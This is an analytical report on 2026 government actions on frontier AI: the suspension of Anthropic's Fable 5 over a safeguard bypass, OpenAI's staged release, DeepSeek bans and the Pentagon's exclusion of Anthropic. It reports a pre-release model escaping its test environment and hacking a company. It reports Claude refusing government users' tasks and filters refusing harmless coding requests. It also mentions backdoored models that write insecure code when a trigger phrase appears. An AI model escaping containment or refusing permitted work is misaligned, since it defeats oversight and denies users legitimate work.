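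Anthropic and the government contradict each other on how serious the bypass was, and Anthropic has offered more evidence on this point. It named the models it tested, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no technical findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked about his bureau's analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

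However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and it is also the source for what CAISI concluded. Its account also became less reassuring over time. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of flaws, but on 30 June the company disclosed the code for exploiting one of them.

### A legal theory no court tested

Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd and doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Under the rules, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but a Fable 5 user receives only answers, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service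 outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with its models. The essay's counterargument is that the rules do not treat giving object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

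Another possible argument is that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) finds this arguable in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The argument would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

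Kessler said the order went through no interagency review and did not need one. Legion LegalTech, an American company, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether Commerce could issue a similar order again.

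### What the government obtained

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic made three commitments, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

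The most concrete result was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, blocking dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The figure covers only that technique, and the company expects people to find others.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, and provide computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this might have narrowed the June dispute, because scoring the added capability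 requires the comparison with other models that Anthropic made only afterwards.

It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway. It described its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. The biggest change was probably the threat attached to the commitments, which also cover models Anthropic has not yet built.

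### What users lost

Fable 5 came back slightly worse for programmers. Anthropic had already set its filters to refuse many harmless requests at launch, and the new classifier flags even more during routine coding and debugging. The service sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Subscribers also faced tighter limits on use. On most plans they could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy usage credits to use it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that full availability would follow, but Anthropic's terms did not include this.

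The government does not appear to have required these limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, says Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions because of concerns about computing capacity. He thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the plan untenable. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans, at half of those plans' limits, while subscribers on cheaper plans still needed credits to use it.

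### OpenAI's staged release

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Axios reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, a few hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5.

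Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported on how officials cleared customers. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public in July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had given the release a green light. A White House official rejected that description and, citing Trump's order, said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

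That is hard to reconcile with how the administration had behaved. When Lutnick announced the return of Fable 5, he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

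The staged release may have given the government time to test GPT-5.6, but choosing which customers got access could not address risks that arise before launch. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported in late July that a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped its test environment and hacked a technology start-up, with no customer involved. A Democrat and a Republican in the House responded with a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

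### A secret framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and leaves out open models. Axios reported in September that officials presented the final version to selected companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so those companies were relying largely on memory. The framework also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release.

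The government has a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Secrecy about deadlines and procedures is harder to justify. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. The secrecy also helps the largest developers because they have read the rules and smaller rivals have not, as Stan argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Stigler expected established firms to seek this kind of advantage from regulation, although the White House's decision does not show that any company asked for it.

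Anthropic has since released successors to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the latest as available to individual subscribers, businesses and developers, at a lower price than the previous version. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the statutory process for blocking unsafe releases that Anthropic called for in June.

### Keeping the models from foreign intelligence services

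The June order kept Fable 5 from foreign military intelligence for 18 days, but only because Anthropic shut off access for everyone, and the model had already been public for three days. The Next Web mentioned a possible concern that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass, but stressed that the reporting relied on anonymous sources. Foreigners could use Fable 5 again once Lutnick lifted the control, and Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Any lasting protection comes from better filters and reporting, since the nationality rule is gone.

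How much risk the order removed while it lasted depends on whether Anthropic or officials were right about the bypass. If Anthropic was right, other models had a relative hazard of about 1 for the tasks in Amazon's report, so losing Fable 5 barely hindered an attacker. One of those models was Chinese, and American export controls could not stop China's military from using it. If officials were right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, the other models were much weaker substitutes and the shutdown removed a real danger.

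Unlike the bypass, fear of foreign access could explain the suspension of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards, so a way around those safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations. Lutnick also let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, and he limited it to approved organisations in the United States.

But this part of the order also had a security drawback. Project Glasswing's members used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, and they lost access to it for two weeks. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its other partners, including foreign ones, could have the model.

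### Whether the fix needed a ban

The new classifier closed the bypass that officials had complained about, so the order achieved this aim in the narrow sense. But there is little evidence that Anthropic would have left the bypass open without a ban. Officials first contacted Anthropic about the problem on the day they issued the order, so the company had at most a few hours to show whether it would act voluntarily.

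Anthropic also had reasons to fix the bypass without an order. It sold Fable 5 on the promise of strong safeguards, and it had already filed confidentially to go public. A developer can train and install a new classifier while a hosted model is running, although users could have kept using the bypass until the classifier was ready. That delay would have been serious only if the officials' account, rather than Anthropic's, was correct.

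The order may even have slowed the repair. It barred Anthropic's foreign staff from both models, and Rozenshtein warned at the time that controls on employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick let the foreign staff use Mythos 5 again only after two weeks.

The order more plausibly influenced other developers, since OpenAI accepted a staged release soon afterwards. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on the launch since before the Fable order, so fear of a ban can explain only part of its cooperation.

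### Whether comparable models were treated alike

The House members asked Lutnick whether he had evaluated all models against the same standard and whether other developers would receive similar letters. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout, although Anthropic said the model could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Commerce Department restricted one product for something that competing products could also do.

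The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 was closer to its treatment of Anthropic's models. It held back both companies' strongest models because of their hacking abilities, and both went on general release after roughly two to three weeks. But Anthropic had to withdraw a product customers were already using or risk prosecution, while OpenAI delayed a launch and kept its existing models on the market. Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. OpenAI involved the government before its launch, and no one reported a bypass like the one Amazon had found in Fable 5. But Anthropic says it also worked with the government before launch.

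Political hostility toward Anthropic may also have been a motive. The company was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to exclude it as a supplier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof that the exclusion had been right. But Hegseth did not issue the export control, and the later request to OpenAI suggests that the concern about hacking was genuine.

The August framework is the clearest case of unequal treatment because it leaves out open models. A voluntary American review could not bind Chinese developers, but American companies publish open models too. If open models reach the hacking abilities of closed ones after six to seven months, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos 5 by early 2027, and the framework would not cover its release.

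## Bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so no government can switch the models off the way the Commerce Department switched off Fable 5. Governments have instead restricted DeepSeek's app, its handling of personal data, or officials' use of its products.

### The first restrictions

Italy's data-protection authority acted first, restricting DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data on 30 January 2025, as it had done with OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, after the authority asked what data the company collected. The order does not affect people who run the downloaded weights on their own computers, but this gap does not undermine its aim because they send DeepSeek no data.

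South Korea's suspension is the clearest case of a restriction followed by a fix. DeepSeek stopped new downloads there on 15 February 2025 at the request of the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission then found that DeepSeek had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine in April and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

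The suspension dealt with unauthorised sharing but left DeepSeek's own servers in China. Anyone worried mainly about access by the Chinese state had as much reason to worry in May as in January. That sort of concern led South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries to block DeepSeek on their own computers in February 2025, a separate measure reported by The Korea Times.

Taiwan and Australia also focused on official use. On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, because the service sends data abroad and could leak information. On 4 February, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and block access to them. The order did not cover government-owned corporations such as Australia Post. Citizens in both places could still use the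 app privately.

Several American states took similar steps in the same weeks. Virginia's order bars state employees from using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, contractors from using it on equipment the state owns or leases, and anyone from using it over a state wireless network, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A visitor to a state office therefore can't use DeepSeek on the guest Wi-Fi but can use it over mobile data. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills that would keep other Chinese AI models off state devices too.

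The last column of this table gives the likely reach of each measure, judged from its wording.

| Measure | Dates | Main aim | Whom it restricts | Does it cover downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data order | From 30 January 2025 | Protect personal data | DeepSeek | No |
| South Korea's app suspension | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Compliance with privacy law | DeepSeek, and so new users | No |
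| Taiwan's official ban | From 31 January 2025 | Prevent leaks of information | Agencies and critical infrastructure | Unclear |
| Australia's official ban | From 4 February 2025 | Protect government systems | Most federal bodies | Probably |
| Virginia's order | From 11 February 2025 | Protect state data and systems | State staff, contractors and network users | Probably, on state devices |
| US Homeland Security order | From 24 July 2026 | Protect federal data and systems | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Yes |

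### The Homeland Security order

US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the federal order on 24 July 2026, but the public learned of it only on 19 October, when the government released a notice for the next day's Federal Register. The order is in the appendix.

According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove any DeepSeek products already on their systems, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both requirements took effect immediately.

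An agency that wants to keep a product can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. It must give a compelling justification, such as harm to a mission-critical function, and can propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, decides whether to grant the exception.

Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published on 20 October. If it began on publication, it ends on 19 December. The difference matters most to software suppliers. An agency may have known about the order since July, but a supplier that first heard of it in October might have had no chance to persuade its customer to seek an exception.

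Research may need an exception too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. If the order applies to test computers, the centre's staff would need CISA's approval to study DeepSeek's weights on them.

The order does not apply to national security systems or to systems that handle the most restricted intelligence. A law passed in December 2025 already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, what appears to be the same provision prohibits the "DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service, with exceptions for national security and research.

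A Senate bill covering executive agencies has similar wording. It applies to the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Read literally, both texts are narrower than Mullin's order, because an official who loads DeepSeek's model weights into another company's software is arguably not using DeepSeek's application.

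Mullin's order is also more open than the first order under the same 2018 law. In that one, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' purchasing. It gave no justification, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. For Mullin's order, Homeland Security published a summary of the risks it saw in DeepSeek and cited sources that outsiders can check, including the company's privacy policy and a security firm's analysis of its iPhone app.

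### Finding DeepSeek inside other software

An agency can find DeepSeek's app on its phones with an ordinary inventory of installed software. Finding DeepSeek in third-party products is much harder, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls these products a "major tracking challenge".

Suppose an agency subscribes to a tool that summarises legal documents. The tool's maker might send each document to DeepSeek's servers in China or run DeepSeek's weights on rented computers in Ohio. In both cases, the agency's network records show only a connection to the toolmaker. Some products also choose between several models for each request, often based on price, so a tool that did not use DeepSeek in October could start using it in November without any visible change.

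An agency cannot reliably find out which model a tool runs on by asking the tool. The tool's maker can instruct or retrain the model to give another name, and models sometimes misidentify themselves without being told to. An expert with access to the weights could compare them with DeepSeek's published files, but customers of a hosted service do not receive them. In practice, the agency has to rely on what the supplier discloses.

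It is also unclear what counts as "DeepSeek implementations." A renamed copy of DeepSeek's model clearly does, but the smaller models that DeepSeek made in January 2025 by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on the outputs of its own R1 are harder to classify. An American company might have built a product on one of these smaller models, used DeepSeek to write some of the training data for an otherwise unrelated model, or used it only to help write a product's code. On a broad reading, the order covers all of these uses, but many suppliers have probably not kept the records needed to tell whether their products involved any of them.

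Contractors face a similar problem. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a standard clause in federal contracts bars them from providing a product from an excluded source or using one in performing the contract. When the Acronis order came out, Mondaq advised affected contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they had supplied or used the company's products. But a legal commentary in the National Law Review said the clause left contractors to guess what counts as prohibited "use". The inquiry may be harder for AI models, because a company knowingly installs backup software like Acronis's, while a programmer may not know which model a coding assistant uses.

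### Data sent to China and weights run elsewhere

Homeland Security's case against the app is fairly direct, because whatever an official types goes to servers the Chinese state can reach. Creating an account also gives DeepSeek personal information, and the company may track users' devices. The department also cited research that found several critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app, which could expose data to people other than DeepSeek or the Chinese state.

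None of this applies when an agency runs the weights on its own computers or uses a copy hosted by an American cloud company. Homeland Security bans these uses too, saying that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That describes a possibility, and it covers two quite different risks.

The first risk is that someone hides harmful code in the downloaded file. Agencies can largely prevent this by accepting only file formats that store numbers and cannot run commands. The second risk is that the model behaves badly. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting the model's billions of numbers. A model can also be easy for outsiders to manipulate even if its developer meant no harm.

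The danger depends on what the agency lets the model do. A manipulated model on an isolated computer can give bad advice, but one that can read email and send messages can also leak documents, even if it runs on a server in the United States. Hosting the weights in the United States therefore ends the routine flow of data to China, but data could still get there in other ways.

Homeland Security could have banned the app and DeepSeek's own online service while letting agencies run the weights under supervision. A complete ban is simpler because an agency that cannot see inside a supplier's product cannot easily check whether it sends data to China or runs a local copy. But the agency also cannot easily check whether the product uses DeepSeek at all, which makes a complete ban hard to enforce. If it relies on its suppliers' word for that, it could also ask them where they process its data.

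Until removal is complete, Homeland Security encourages agencies to monitor incoming and outgoing network traffic, log attempts to take data and flag unusual activity. These measures work best for the app, because an agency can spot connections to DeepSeek's servers. If official data went to a supplier and then to China, the agency's own logs would not show the transfer to China.

The order covers only DeepSeek and its affiliates, but Moonshot and Alibaba also publish capable models and are subject to the same Chinese laws. An agency could switch from DeepSeek's app to Moonshot's, comply with the order, and still send its data to a Chinese company. Other rules might prevent this, and an official who had just received such an order would probably hesitate to switch. The Georgia and Kansas bills would close this gap because they cover Chinese models in general.

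### What the usage figures can show

The success of the official bans depends first on how many officials used DeepSeek. Neither Bot Mutiny nor The Korea Times gives a figure for its use in American civilian agencies before July 2026, or for the number of products those agencies have removed since. Without a starting figure, nobody can tell whether the bans ended widespread use or prohibited something hardly anyone did.

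The same gap weakens claims about the cost. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a prediction by Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, that the order would substantially raise what American agencies and contractors pay for AI. That could be true only if they relied heavily on DeepSeek. If they barely used it, both the cost and the security benefit are small.

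South Korea's suspension should be easier to study, because research firms use panels of phones to estimate how many people use an app each month. Download counts would be misleading, because the suspension cut official downloads to roughly zero by design, while existing users kept the app and others could use the website. Even a fall in monthly users couldn't all be attributed to the suspension, because DeepSeek's app became very popular worldwide in late January 2025, and many people who tried it out of curiosity would have stopped by March anyway.

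A difference-in-differences comparison with a country that had a similar surge but no suspension, such as Japan, would allow for this. For Italy, researchers would also have to account for people whose visits appear to come from another country because they use a virtual private network (VPN).

A ban on the app could also lead some people to run the weights themselves, and these figures would not include them. A regulator concerned only with personal data would consider that shift a success.

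### China's objection

The day after the notice became public, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed the "overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicisation of trade and technology. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm.

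The coverage of Mao's remarks includes no direct reply from Washington, so the American case has to be inferred from the order itself. That case is strong for the app, because a government can reasonably refuse to let its employees enter official business into a service that a rival state can search, and such a rule does not restrict private users. China's objection is stronger against the ban on American-hosted copies, for which Homeland Security cited a possible danger but no discovered malware. It would be stronger still if officials applied the order to products whose only link to DeepSeek is some training data.

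Chinese law also does not easily explain the choice of DeepSeek alone, because it applies to DeepSeek's Chinese rivals too. But a government that exaggerated threats to suppress China's AI industry would have had little reason to stop at one company. Homeland Security may have started with the best-known one.

Diplomacy has affected how hard Washington presses DeepSeek. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding the company to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts American exports to the firms on it. In June 2026 the administration was still holding back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). This lends some support to the complaint that Washington mixes security with politics, although here politics worked in DeepSeek's favour.

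### Whether private companies will follow

The order does not stop private companies from using DeepSeek for non-government work. But experts predicted that it could influence which models software firms, cloud providers and other businesses choose, according to The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (24 October 2026).

This could plausibly happen through software suppliers. A company that sells the same product to a bank and a federal agency would have to maintain two versions to keep DeepSeek in the bank's. Dropping DeepSeek from both may be cheaper, especially if another model works about as well. Large customers might then ask their own suppliers to confirm that their products don't use DeepSeek. A start-up with no government customers doesn't have the same reason to switch.

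Companies may also avoid building products on DeepSeek, or on any Chinese model, because they expect wider restrictions. In July, after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Axios reported that parts of the administration were reviving efforts to impose de facto bans on foreign open models (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). Ma described procurement bans as part of an American strategy to raise the political risk and compliance costs of using Chinese models. He still expected the order to have little effect on their adoption worldwide, since anyone can download and run them.

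DeepSeek's low prices, however, give companies a reason to use it. Its models are mostly free, and it released a faster and cheaper version only days before the notice. American companies were also already using a lot of Chinese AI. Zhang's article on the DeepSeek order cites a CNBC figure that Chinese models had handled more than 30 per cent of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, every week since early February.

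The prediction remains unconfirmed. On 2 November, *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026) argued that Washington's restrictions were hurting American start-ups. That fits the idea that the order affects private business, but the article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine with an interest in portraying the restrictions as self-defeating. Harm to start-ups also does not show that companies have stopped using DeepSeek. The article came out only two weeks after the order became public, which gave companies little time to review their suppliers and replace a model.

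A better test would compare DeepSeek's share of American companies' tokens with the shares of other Chinese developers. If companies are reacting to the order itself, DeepSeek should lose share to Moonshot and Alibaba after 19 October. If they fear a wider ban, all three should lose share to American models.

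## The US government's exclusion of Anthropic as a supplier

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company whose Claude models it already used for classified work, after the two sides failed to agree on how the armed forces could use them. It acted under the same 2018 law that Homeland Security used to exclude DeepSeek less than five months later.

### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses it denied ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon worked under those limits for about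 two years without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. Officials wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. If he was right about the law, a contract limited to lawful uses could still allow such surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

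On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out.

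### What the designation forbids

About an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a firm selling boots to the army from using Claude to answer its civilian customers. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised such a rule.

The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, covers less. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a company's products could let someone sabotage, manipulate or disrupt government systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court.

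| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can block | Anthropic's products in national security systems, including through subcontractors | Contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use Anthropic for Pentagon work |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
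| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

A contractor can therefore use Claude in its commercial business but not to carry out work for the Pentagon. That boundary is hard to draw if, for example, programmers used Claude to write software that the company sells to both civilian and military customers. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors that drop them will give up uses of Claude that the designation allows.

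### The security argument

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then emphasised a different danger, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in the next version it delivered. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before they use it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

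The appeals court relied on a more plausible danger. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude, so the model could refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. He wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Thayer (2026), who supported the government in court, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

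The known incidents are less alarming in detail. Government lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The overseas dispute appears to have begun when an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, questioned Claude's use in the operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

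A commander should not have to wait for a refusal in combat to learn that a model is unreliable. That is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

### A contract dispute or retaliation

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memo one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

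Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that the Pentagon hired Anthropic in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when he refused the "all lawful uses" term.

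Michael's email fits Katsas's explanation, since a signed contract would have ended a dispute over terms. But the two motives cannot be fully separated by date, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract and publicly criticised the Pentagon's demands. The contract dispute gave the Pentagon a reason to drop Claude, but it does not explain why the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had no part in the negotiations, did so too. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strongest for Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's announcement about contractors, neither of which the appeals court was reviewing.

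The judges also disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that section 4713 does not require bad intent, and that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". The quotation is taken from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court.

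Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The ruling could affect many other suppliers, since software licences often restrict what customers may do.

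On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warned that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

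The request for the full court to rehear the case was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion remains in force.

### Who replaced Claude

On 15 June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). A day earlier, Hegseth had boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever", though up to a third of the workflows may still have depended on its models. The Pentagon's figure may overstate progress if staff moved the easiest work first.

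As of 11 September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon's original instructions, dated 5 March, had set a 180-day deadline, which passed at the start of September. Lin blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March, but her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, so it does not obviously explain the delay.

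The exclusion mainly benefited Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In June the Pentagon was testing models from all three to replace Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 31 August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The Pentagon approved OpenAI's product for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Anthropic had still been negotiating to join GenAI.mil, so its rivals gained business there that it had hoped to win.

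*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had already chosen all three companies alongside Anthropic in July 2025. The exclusion therefore divided the work among fewer established suppliers.

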